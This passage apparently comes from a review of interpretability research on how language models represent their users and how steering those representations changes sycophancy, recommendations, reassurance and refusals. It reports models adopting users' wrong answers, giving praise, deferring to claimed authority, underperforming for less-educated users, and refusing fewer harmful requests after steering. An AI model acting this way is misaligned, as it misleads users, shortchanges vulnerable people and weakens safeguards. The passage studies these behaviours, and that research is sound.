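Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on plainly stated traits transfer badly to natural conversations. The probes scored at least 0.98 on statements such as "I don't have much money", but only 0.39 to 0.43 when predicting the beliefs the models had formed in ordinary conversations, not far above the chance level of 0.34. This casts some doubt on how far results from scripted introductions apply to ordinary use. However, the two tests had different targets, the stated trait in the first and the model's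 own multiple-choice answer in the second.

The study's most important test for social behaviour measured refusals. Llama normally refused 98 per cent of a set of harmful requests, but only 62 per cent when the researchers steered the inferred user from adversarial to benign. Steering the user's inferred gender or using random directions of the same size lowered the figure to 87 per cent, so about 11 points of the 36-point drop could come from disturbing the network in any way.

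The rest of the drop may not come from a belief about the user. About half of the training data came from a collection of prompts meant to break safety rules, so the conversations that the model classed as adversarial probably contained many harmful requests. The direction may represent how dangerous the request looks as well as who is asking. It was also nearly the same as the directions for trusting AI, tolerating its errors and being friendly instead of hostile, so an edit that makes a user seem less hostile could affect apologies for reasons other than the user's intent.

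### Removing a trait's direction

Pushing a model towards a trait can change its reply even if the model would normally ignore that trait. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether film recommendations depend on directions linked to race, gender and age. They wrote 50 sets of matched conversations in which the user either gave cultural hints, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, or made neutral remarks. Every conversation ended with the same request for five films.

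Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the film recommendations in all five models tested, while hints that the user was White changed them in none. The researchers measured how much the activations differed between the conversations in each pair, at layers that patching had identified as carrying the effect. Where the hints strongly affected the recommendations, larger differences in the activations went with larger changes in the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87.

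They then averaged the differences for a trait to get a direction *v* of length 1, and weakened or reversed it in three of the models:

edited activation = *h* − α (*h*·*v*) *v*

Setting α to 1 removes the direction exactly, as in ordinary ablation. Larger values push the activation the opposite way. In the earlier example, an α of 5 would turn (3, 4) into (−12, 4) instead of (0, 4), a push strong enough to be closer to steering than to removal.

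In Qwen3-8B, the share of recommended films stereotypically linked to the user's hinted race fell steadily as α increased. When the conversation also contained hints about age, the share fell by 13 percentage points at α = 5, or about two-thirds of a film per list. Editing along a random direction had almost no effect. The edit often reduced stereotyping more than an instruction to ignore demographics did. In Mistral, that instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

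Few of the edits affected only the intended trait. Yan and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and trait in conversations with hints about two traits. The edit significantly reduced stereotypical films for the intended trait in seven combinations, and in three of those seven it left the other trait's films unchanged. In the clearest case, removing the gender direction in Mistral lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 points and hardly affected films linked to race. These results use the edit strength that worked best for each combination, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the edits work.

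Even a clean removal would not show what the model had represented. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get suggestions for films about Black families because the model has inferred the user's race, or because Kwanzaa is associated with those films. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these two explanations, and they do not claim that the models infer anyone's identity.

### Which replies the edits have changed

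Researchers have changed replies by editing all the main demographic traits, country, occupation and religion. Success varies with the model. Editing the compressed user state flipped the inferred continent 75 per cent of the time in Llama but 18 per cent in Qwen. All the models whose replies changed in these experiments had between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The evidence from stronger models is behavioural. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of harmful requests when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher. The study did not edit a user model, so the effect could come from the name itself.

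Steering is much more common than removal. Of the five editing studies, only the one by Yan and colleagues removed a direction that natural hints had produced, and its largest reported effects came from going beyond removal. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that a user model can influence recommendations, but weaker evidence that ordinary recommendations depend on one.

An edit's effect may also depend on the rest of the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a case where the same steering had opposite effects in an empty prompt and in a full conversation. The dashboard study steered replies to single questions, so its success rates may not hold after ten turns with an upset user.

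The largest gap is in what the studies measured. They scored films, outfits, prices, the contents of information boxes, answers about the user, and refusals. Only refusal resembles social behaviour, and it is not an apology. Cheng and colleagues showed that steering a model's assumptions about users changes how much it validates them, but validation is broader than reassurance. Any new test would also have to rule out side effects on style. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) gives an example in which steering a Gemma model on an unrelated trait made its answer more emotional.

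One question in the dashboard study, among the 30 for education, bears directly on reassurance. The user says "I'm struggling with anxiety" and asks for ways to cope. The researchers steered one reply towards a user with little schooling and another towards a user with a college education, but GPT-4 judged only which reply suited which level of education. The full replies to all 120 questions are published, so someone could count the comforting sentences in this pair. However, one pair is too few to support a conclusion, and the edit changed the user's inferred schooling, not their distress.

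## Expertise and opinions: what models encode and whether it changes their answers

A user asks for the capital of Australia and adds, "I believe the answer is Sydney." A chatbot that would otherwise have said Canberra says Sydney. Researchers have traced how this behaviour, called sycophantic agreement, arises inside the network in much more detail than they have for reassurance or apology.

When a reply follows the user's opinion, the network may be reacting only to a claim in its text, not using a model of the user. In ordinary writing, a passage that puts forward an answer usually goes on to use it, and the person who put it forward is often right. A network that has learned this pattern needs only to register that the prompt named Sydney, without representing who named it, whether they meant it or what they would like to hear.

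*BASIL* (2025) treats a user's belief as possible evidence, so it can be reasonable for a model to move somewhat towards it. The paper therefore compares how far a model moves when a belief is attributed to the user, to a third party or to nobody in particular. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also raises the possibility that models respond to a claim regardless of who makes it. It proposes testing for approval-seeking by telling the model that the user can't see its reply. This should change the answer if the model agrees with people to please them, but not if it is reacting only to the claim.

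### What a stated opinion does to the answer

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters on four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. In one version, the user also wrote "I believe the right answer is" followed by a wrong option chosen at random. The models picked that option 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

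These figures include questions that a model could not have answered anyway, where following a hint may be the best it can do. Two of the seven models, OPT and Pythia, had only been pretrained, but still picked the user's option at least 46.6 per cent of the time. A model can therefore agree at a high rate without any training on human approval.

To find where the answer changes, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the vector at an earlier layer to show which answer that layer favours. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the first ten layers favoured neither answer. Runs with and without the user's opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19. With the opinion, the model leaned towards the user's option by about layer 19 and never formed the strong preference for the correct answer that it showed without the opinion.

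They then patched activations between the two runs. Copying the activation from the plain run into the opinion run cut agreement by 36 percentage points, and the reverse patch raised agreement to 47 per cent. This is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it seems, because they patched Llama at layer 32, its last layer. The answer is more or less fixed by then, so the patch mostly swaps one finished answer for another.

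### How the opinion reaches the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) looked for the earlier steps in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The study used science, medicine and engineering questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a wrong answer. For about a third of the questions Llama could demonstrably answer correctly, at least one wrong opinion changed its answer.

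They needed to separate the handling of an opinion from the ordinary work of choosing an answer. For comparison, they made prompts with no opinion in which two options had exchanged letters, so that the correct answer moved from D to B, for example. The model's output changes here too, but only because it has followed the new labels. They then patched activations at the last token from the plain run into each of the altered runs, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

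recovery = (*patched* − *altered*) / (*plain* − *altered*)

Each term is the network's score for the original letter minus its score for the new one. A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

When only the labels had changed, recovery stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped. When the user had stated an opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that the network first registers the opinion at the last token, then several layers later retrieves an answer biased by that opinion.

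In Llama, a few attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between positions, are responsible for most of the model's registering of the user's opinion. The researchers kept only questions on which the model gave in, so agreement started at 100 per cent. Patching the four most influential heads reduced it to 13.5 per cent. Ablating a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the user gave a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points when the user gave none. In Mistral and Gemma, this role was spread across more heads.

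These heads seem to carry a pointer to one of the answers under discussion, and do not simply copy a letter or word. Chen and colleagues repeated the patching with free-form trivia questions, with opinions given after the model had answered, and with opinions that described an answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. In each case, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. Moving a head's output into an unrelated question made the first question's wrong answer only slightly more likely, about a fifth as much as moving the output of the heads that retrieve answers.

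So the network represents which answer somebody has put forward, but a comparison with the pretrained version of Llama suggests that it need not represent the user as believing that answer. The pretrained version has no chat format and no fixed user, so the researchers replaced the opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)." Seven of its ten strongest early heads were also among the ten strongest in the chat version when that version was given an equally impersonal statement. The mechanism therefore works even when the text doesn't attribute the claim to anyone. Later training strengthened it. The ten strongest early heads in the chat version had more than twice the effect that they had in the pretrained one, while the heads that retrieve answers barely changed.

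A user who only asks "Are you sure?" doesn't propose an answer for these heads to register. In that case, the heads involved were mostly different, though four of the top ten were the same. Several of them encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. A chatbot that backs down after an objection, with or without an apology, may therefore be doing something different from one that adopts a stated opinion.

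Activations also seem to reveal more about coming agreement than the visible text does in some models, but not in others. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared probes with text-only predictors in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The probes did better by 15.2 percentage points in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but the text-only predictors did better by 8.7 points in Falcon-H1R.

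### Whether it matters who makes the claim

Whether a model accepts a wrong answer can depend on who endorses it. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure". The source's endorsement overturned between 45 and 88 per cent of previously correct answers in seven of eight models. The user's endorsement had a smaller effect in most models.

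They then averaged the change in activations that each kind of endorsement caused, and removed the resulting directions one at a time. The table shows how much each removal changed the rate of agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with a source | Agreement with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
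| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The two directions were almost parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 means identical), but removing them had different effects. The difference was less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did.

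In a stricter test, Kumar and Chopra left the prompt unchanged and edited only how the network encoded the attribution. They took the difference between the average activations for the two attributions, subtracted what both had in common, and added the remainder at the words that named the speaker. Shifting the encoding of a source's claim towards "user" closed 55 to 61 per cent of the gap in agreement between source and user claims, and the models agreed more with a user's claim when its encoding was moved towards "source".

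These models therefore encode something about where a claim comes from, and their answers depend on it. This is more than reacting to the claim alone, but much less than a model of the person. The edit may also have changed how reliable the claim seemed, since one speaker was a verified expert and the other was only "the user". Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that the edit may not isolate the speaker's identity.

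The direction of the effect fits poorly with the strategic explanation. A chatbot that agreed to win approval should give the user's opinion more weight than a stranger's, but here it gave the user's opinion less. But the other source was also better evidence, which could have outweighed any tendency to please the user. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the same credentials to a user ("I believe") and to someone else ("they believe"). All seven models agreed more with the user, by 13.6 points on average.

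That fits approval-seeking, but OPT and Pythia showed the effect too, and they had no training that would make "I" mean a user whose approval matters. For a pretrained network, "I" refers to whoever is writing, and the same writer will probably supply the next words. Someone who has just written that they believe the answer is B is likely to answer B. Predicting that answer may involve representing the writer, as in Andreas's encyclopedia example, but it doesn't require representing a listener to please.

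### Whether models encode the user's expertise

Wang and colleagues also had users introduce themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced. A beginner might have just started exploring high-school statistics, while an advanced user might be an expert in abstract algebra. The user's stated level changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 points within any one model. The researchers attribute this to the models not encoding the user's authority at all.

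Their evidence for this comes from the last layers of two models. In Llama, they reduced the activations to the few dimensions that varied most and found that the activations for the three levels of expertise overlapped. The averages for intermediate and advanced users had a cosine similarity of 0.997, and those for beginners and advanced users had a similarity of 0.903. Prompts that gave an opinion but no self-description formed a separate cluster.

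The models may still represent expertise despite this result, because the method keeps only the largest differences between prompts and could discard a small but consistent one. The source and user directions in Kumar and Chopra's study were about as similar as these averages, yet the models treated them differently. The similarities also fall in the order that a graded representation would produce, with beginners furthest from advanced users. A probe trained on earlier layers would be a better test than looking at the last layer, where the network is already preparing to output a letter.

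Models do respond to the rank of someone other than the user. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave models medical exam questions with a hint in which a person of stated rank endorsed a wrong answer. When that person was a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60 per cent to 15 per cent in Llama, 29 per cent in Qwen and 34 per cent in Gemma. The same hint from a first-year medical student barely changed accuracy. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that influence also rose with the endorser's rank in several other domains, and that high-ranking endorsers made the models more confident in their errors.

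The difference from Wang and colleagues' result may come from the prompts. Joswin and colleagues put the hint after the question, while Wang and colleagues put the opinion before it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's claim from the start of a prompt to the end, without changing the words, raised sycophancy by 2.6 to 9.9 points in all five models tested. The prompts also described expertise differently. "Board-certified physician" is a recognised qualification for answering a medical question, while Wang and colleagues' users described themselves in stock phrases. To test whether it matters that the expert is the user, a study would have to vary that separately from the order of the prompt and the type of expertise.

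Joswin and colleagues could not find a general direction for authority. For each question, they took the difference between the activations with and without the physician's hint. Adding that difference to a run without a hint reproduced 63 to 82 per cent of the changed answers. Adding the average difference over all questions worked no better than adding a random direction. They infer that the authority signal depends on the content of each question. Another possibility is that the individual differences mostly encoded the letter of the new answer, which would cancel out when averaged over many questions.

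Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, did find a general direction. They averaged a model's activations over users' statements about themselves, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average over ones such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They tested the direction in two Gemma models and one Llama model, on 2,000 work-related questions from 20 occupations. In nearly every occupation, the activations extended further along the direction when the user named a job relevant to the question than when the job was irrelevant.

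Steering along the direction towards "expert" made the replies harder to read, and steering towards "novice" made them easier. The researchers scored each reply by averaging two standard reading-level formulas, one based on word and sentence length and the other on sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words. This effect contradicts the claim that models encode nothing about expertise, although the two studies used different models and measured different behaviour. A model could adapt its vocabulary to an expert without deferring to the expert's opinion.

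The direction may not be specific to the user. In a second task, the models read 111 CVs and decided whether to hire each candidate for an IT job, so the relevant expertise was the candidate's rather than the user's. Steering towards expertise raised the smaller Gemma model's hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 per cent, and steering away lowered it to 24.8. Steering also changed Llama's decisions, but the candidates Llama rejected often scored higher on the direction than those it accepted, so the direction did not explain the choices it normally made.

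Some of what the direction measured also appeared to have no effect on the replies. In some models, the measured expertise shifted with the user's stated race or gender, but the reading level of the replies largely did not. The reading level did differ between high-income and low-income users.

### Agreement and praise can vary separately

If one mechanism produced all flattering behaviour, the findings about agreement would carry over to reassurance. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether one mechanism does, using simple arithmetic and factual statements that the models knew. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model repeats the 5, the agreement is sycophantic; if the user says 6 and the model repeats it, the agreement is genuine. The model might also praise the user in either case.

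The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour from differences in average activations. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

Steering then mainly changed the behaviour it targeted. In Qwen3-30B, averaged over layers, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of such agreement by 16.6 points, while the largest change in either of the other behaviours averaged 1 point. Praise was easiest to steer in Llama 3.1 8B, where it moved by 38.8 points, but another behaviour also moved by 7.9 points. On a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, the effects were smaller but still selective.

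None of this requires the network to represent what the user believes. Sycophantic agreement always involved repeating a false statement when the model had the right answer, so the direction that separates it from genuine agreement may partly mark falsehood. The result for praise is more relevant to reassurance, because it shows that the reasons models agree with people may not explain why they say kind things.

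Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a limit to such steering by giving Llama 3 8B both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. For example, the user thinks cats are better than dogs in one conversation and the opposite in another. The model agreed with both sides on seven topics, mostly matters of taste. On settled facts, it agreed only with the correct side.

Buchan then steered the model against agreement, using the average difference between replies that disagreed and replies that agreed. Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell by 89 per cent. But agreement with true statements that had started at a similar level also fell, by 14 per cent, and the model became less willing to affirm that the Earth is round. Testing only the claim that the Earth is flat would not have shown this, because the model almost never agreed with it before steering.

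The activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied different regions, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Buchan concludes that it may be possible to detect a distinction in a model's activations without being able to control it by changing them. The difference in activations might come from the subject matter, since one group was mostly about pets, drinks and seasons and the other about science and history.

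Buchan's results are compatible with those of Vennemeyer and colleagues. Buchan pooled all agreement when computing the direction and steered at layer 8, where Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two kinds of agreement still hard to tell apart. Buchan's main results also come from a single model, and steering hardly worked on Mistral.

The prompt had an even larger effect than steering. Under the original instructions, which told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, it agreed with 93 per cent of the sycophantic statements. With a neutral instruction and the same user opinions, it agreed with 5 per cent. Whatever the model represented about the user's belief was not enough to produce much agreement without the friendly role.

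Edits that depend on the activation may do less damage than a constant push. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, measured sycophancy as the change in a model's preference when the user states a belief:

belief push = (preference for the user's option with the belief stated) − (preference for it without)

They ablated a direction for the user's stated belief, which hardly changes activations that don't carry that belief. This method and a trained variant removed up to 90 per cent of the belief's influence in three models. Both preserved the models' other abilities better than constant subtraction did, though general-knowledge scores still fell. The comparison removes the user's whole opinion from the prompt, so it cannot distinguish a reaction to the claim from a representation of the person who holds it.

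### Representing someone else's belief

Language models can represent a belief that differs from the facts, at least in stories. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) gave models stories whose protagonist might not know everything the reader knew, such as a character who leaves the room before someone moves her cup. Probes on many attention heads could predict whether a statement was true given the full story. Probes on most heads could not predict whether the protagonist believed it, but probes on some heads could predict both. Later work on this topic includes *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025).

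Models can therefore represent what a character in a story believes, but they may not do the same for a user in a chat. The heads that Chen and colleagues identified may play no part in representing beliefs, since they respond even to a statement that isn't attributed to anyone. A direct test would use a message that mentions an answer the user doesn't believe, such as "I used to think it was Sydney, until my teacher corrected me." If the network represents the user's belief, the heads should stop marking Sydney as the favoured answer. If they still mark it, they are tracking what the text has put forward.

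### Answers that depend on the user's education

A model's agreement with a user is hard to interpret because the user supplies the answer. Comparing accuracy across users who don't supply one avoids this problem. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) compared models' answers to users who differed in education, English proficiency and country of origin. Every model tested did worse to some degree for users with less education or weaker English, and the largest drops were for users with both. Country of origin mattered much less for users with more formal education. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users.

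Here the prompt contains no wrong answer to adopt, so the mechanism that Chen and colleagues traced cannot be responsible. The model's answer depends on the description of the user. The model might infer that the person knows little and answer accordingly. That would fit the responsive explanation, since people sometimes oversimplify or talk down to those they think uneducated. The model might also continue a badly schooled writer's text with the kind of mistake they would make. The paper suggests that raters' preferences could contribute as well. But we can't rule out, from behaviour alone, a direct association between words about poor schooling and wrong answers.

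Users often want replies adapted to their expertise. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) asked 40 students to rate their own expertise on each of 1,270 queries and to compare ordinary replies with replies written for that level. Average satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5. They also had GPT-4.1 estimate expertise from the text of a query, after seeing ten rated examples from the same student. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.40 when it also had data on how the student typed. Always guessing "novice" would be off by about 0.95, because half the queries came from self-described novices.

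The wording of a question is therefore evidence of the user's expertise, and a chatbot could please people by using it to give more helpful answers. In that case, the strategic and responsive explanations predict the same reply. They would predict different replies to a novice who enjoys being treated as an expert, because the answer that wins this person's approval may be one they don't understand.

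## Reassurance and the user's feelings

Worry is harder to study than a stated opinion because users may only hint at it and a comforting reply can't be marked right or wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of emotions in the model and changed its replies by strengthening or weakening them. Most of these edits affected the emotional tone of the reply and didn't show what the model represented about the user. One small experiment came closer to editing the model's representation of the user's feelings.

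### Finding emotion vectors in Claude

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. The instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey fear through shaking hands or a tight chest. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream from the fiftieth token onwards:

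emotion vector = (average activation over stories about the emotion) − (average over all emotions)

They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues, to make the vectors less sensitive to general features of the text. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

To check the vectors, the researchers wrote 12 messages that each implied an emotion without naming it. One user's dog had died that morning, and another had an intruder at the door and a nearly dead phone. The vector for the intended emotion generally responded to the right message. However, a classifier that only counts words might also associate break-ins with fear, and the researchers did not compare the vectors with one.

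### Danger, mood and wording

In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the dose in the message "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain". As the dose of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, went from safe to dangerous, the emotion vectors responded. The researchers then compared two versions of a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol and wants help getting more. In one the user has taken 1,000 mg, and in the other 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. The dose made no consistent difference in the early layers, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the gap was widest just before Claude's reply.

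A word tally could reproduce this result only if it had learned from its training data which doses are dangerous, so the result is good evidence that Claude represents more than the wording. But it does not show that Claude represents a frightened user, because the user is cheerful in both versions. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activity as the model's assessment of the situation.

A chatbot may comfort people because they are afraid or because the facts are harmless. It might tell the user with the changed mole that most such changes are benign simply because that is true. The dose messages vary the danger but not the user's mood. To test whether the chatbot responds to fear, a researcher could instead have a calm user and a frightened one report the same safe dose. If the frightened user got a more soothing reply, the researcher could check whether the model's representation of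 the user's fear caused the difference.

Another pair of messages varied the user's circumstances. The user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the difference between the two versions persisted while Claude processed the identical part, and the "happy" vector was much more active before the reply to the "really good" version. Information about how things were going for the user was therefore present at the point where the reply begins. But "hard" and "good" have obvious emotional tones, and the researchers did not edit the activations to test whether the reply depended on the difference.

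### Whose feeling the network represents

A chatbot that responds to a user's fear has to distinguish it from other people's. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. When the text returned to one of them, Claude's vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. A template that reacts to any emotional word would not distinguish one person's feelings from the other's. But the scenarios named the emotions, so they do not show that Claude could keep track of feelings it had to infer.

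Emotion-vector activity also changes between the user's message and Claude's reply. In the eight messages that made the "loving" vector more active before the reply, activity at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with activity just before Claude's answer (0.11). Activity just before the answer had a correlation of 0.87 with activity in its first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. An active "loving" vector just before the answer therefore mostly reflects the warmth of the coming reply and isn't evidence that the model represents the user as feeling loving.

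While Claude writes, it represents the user's emotion separately from the current speaker's. The researchers generated dialogues between a person and an AI, choosing each speaker's emotion at random, and computed one set of vectors for the current speaker and another for the other speaker. The two vectors for the same emotion were almost at right angles, so moving the activations along one barely changes their position along the other. Both sets worked the same way whichever speaker was the human, and also for two characters with no connection to AI. Claude therefore carries information about the user's feelings as it replies, but it does this through a general mechanism for representing conversations.

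Sofroniew and colleagues failed to find a representation of a character's emotion that stays active throughout a conversation. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 emotions in dialogues where speakers expressed a feeling, hid it or talked about something else. It was right in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages it responded to most contained little emotion. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

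The network might still retrieve a user's emotion through attention when needed, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A researcher who checks for fear at an arbitrary word could therefore find nothing, even though the information is available when the reply begins.

The search did find a representation of emotions that the situation implies but the speaker does not express. It became active on phrases such as "I am not angry" when the speaker had reason to be. Strengthening it made characters deny their feelings. For example, a man threatened over a debt said he wasn't afraid of anything. Such a representation might help a chatbot recognise a frightened user who claims to be fine, but the researchers did not test this. In their tests with dissatisfied users, the representation for unexpressed anger became active during Claude's own calm replies.

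### Making the reply warmer

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the emotion vectors affect sycophancy. They used conversations in which users made implausible claims or objected to an earlier answer, and scored the replies for sycophancy and harshness. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic. Subtracting any of these made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, but the effect on sycophancy depended on how strongly the vector was added.

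In one conversation, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses, suggested a way to test the belief, and acknowledged that the fear was real. When the researchers added the "loving" vector at a tenth of the length of a typical activation, Claude called the ability a gift and advised the user to paint "joy, healing, and hope". When they subtracted the vector, Claude rejected the belief more bluntly and didn't mention the fear. When they subtracted "calm" instead, Claude swore at the user and demanded that the user see a psychiatrist immediately.

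The unsteered reply is arguably more reassuring, because the user has nothing to fear from the paintings if they do not predict disasters. The loving reply is soothing in tone but leaves the reason for the fear in place. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) separates supportive replies into soothing the user, reframing the situation and endorsing the user's view of it. Endorsement was nearly independent of the other two, so a chatbot can be very soothing without agreeing with the user. An experiment that gives each reply a single score for warmth would not distinguish accurate comfort from false comfort.

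The "loving" vector represents the emotion at work in the current text, and during a reply that emotion belongs to the assistant. Strengthening it made Claude write as a more loving speaker would. It did not directly change how frightened the user seemed to Claude, or how much Claude expected the user to enjoy agreement, so the result is consistent with all three explanations. Under the template explanation, training made the assistant loving towards everyone. Under the responsive explanation, a representation of the user's fear makes the vector more active, and under the strategic explanation, an estimate of the user's approval does. Distinguishing them would require changing whatever controls the vector.

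Other work on emotions has the same limitation. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) found that switching off as few as two to four neurons per layer sharply weakened the representation of an emotion a model was expressing. This shows that a small part of the network can carry much of a reply's emotion, but it is little evidence of how the network represents the user's emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cautions that a model can represent fear as belonging to a user, a fictional character or the assistant's persona. It adds that successful steering may show only that concepts of emotion help the model predict text.

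Steering a model towards empathy has been less effective than steering Claude's emotions. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) compared activations from exchanges in which a supporter showed high or low empathy, and found one direction for emotional warmth and another for expressed understanding of the person's experience. Jisun added the warmth direction to three open models and had a classifier score their replies from 0 to 2. The score rose by 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B, which is 26 per cent of the normal gap between replies to emotional and neutral messages. The rise was only 8 per cent of the gap in Llama and 4 per cent in Gemma.

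The gains came almost entirely from replies to emotional messages. This may mean that the warmth direction can strengthen support that a message already prompts but cannot produce it alone. Removing the warmth direction had no large effect in Llama or Qwen, but the tests used only 15 messages and could not have detected an effect smaller than about one point on a seven-point scale. In Gemma, removing the direction for understanding lowered the classifier's score for understanding from 0.31 to 0.11, and shorter replies did not fully explain the drop. It is unclear whether readers would notice any of these changes, because Jisun's six human raters performed near chance even on pairs written to differ clearly in warmth.

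### Changing what the user seems to feel

In an appendix to the Claude study, the researchers tested how Claude's representation of the other speaker's emotion affects its replies. The user wrote only "Hi, Claude.", and the researchers steered the reply with vectors computed from the assistant's turns in dialogues where the human felt a particular emotion. When they added the vector for a nervous human, Claude said not to worry and offered help. With the vector for a frightened human, it said "You're safe", and with the one for an angry human, it apologised for the inconvenience.

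Vectors for the current speaker's emotion had a different effect. With "afraid", Claude itself wrote as if it were frightened and begged for help. This difference suggests that the model distinguishes being afraid from talking to someone who is. The results are also hard to explain with a template that responds only to the words of a message, because the reply changed even though the message contained no words of fear or anger.

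The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers published one sample per emotion for a single greeting and did not report how often each reaction occurred. Some samples also made little sense. For example, with the vector for a surprised human, Claude introduced itself as a chauffeur at a luxury car dealership. Such replies suggest the edit may have pushed the activations outside their normal range.

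Another problem is that the vectors come from the assistant's turns. An assistant talking to a frightened person will often write something reassuring, so the average over its turns may capture the reassurance as well as the person's fear. The researchers reduced this problem by assigning the assistant's own emotion at random, but they did not remove it, because even a grumpy assistant has to respond to what the person said. They suggest that these vectors partly encode how the current speaker might react. A direction that only meant "write something reassuring" would have produced the same replies, and all three explanations allow for such a direction.

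Similarities between the vectors give some support to the idea that they encode reactions. The vector for an angry human was closest to those for a current speaker who feels sorry, guilty or docile, with cosine similarities of 0.34 to 0.36 for "sorry" and "guilty". The vector for a frightened human was closest to "valiant", followed by "paranoid" and "vigilant", a mix of protectiveness and shared fear. But the vector for a nervous human was closest to "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". Steering with it still made Claude comforting, so similarity between vectors is a poor guide to what Claude will write.

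Across all the emotions, when the other speaker's emotion was more agitated, the current speaker's tended to be calmer (correlation −0.47). How pleasant the emotions were showed no such relationship. People often calm down an agitated friend, so the pattern is consistent with a network that has learned how people react to one another. The researchers warn that it could also arise because Claude wrote the dialogues and may have followed its instructions better when the two assigned emotions went together naturally.

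A cleaner experiment would patch the representation of the user's fear in the user's message, before Claude replies. A researcher could take two matched messages about the same harmless symptom, one calm and one frightened, and copy the relevant activations from each into the other. The researcher could then repeat the test with a message in which only a friend is frightened. If Claude became more reassuring only when the copied fear was the user's own, the effect would depend on something Claude had computed about the user before it began to reply.

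Distinguishing the responsive explanation from the strategic one would still require another test, such as the one with a frightened user who has rewarded alarming answers.

### What changes when a network becomes an assistant

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its pretrained version by measuring how active the same emotion vectors were in each just before the reply. The patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. These changes were nearly the same for both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.90.

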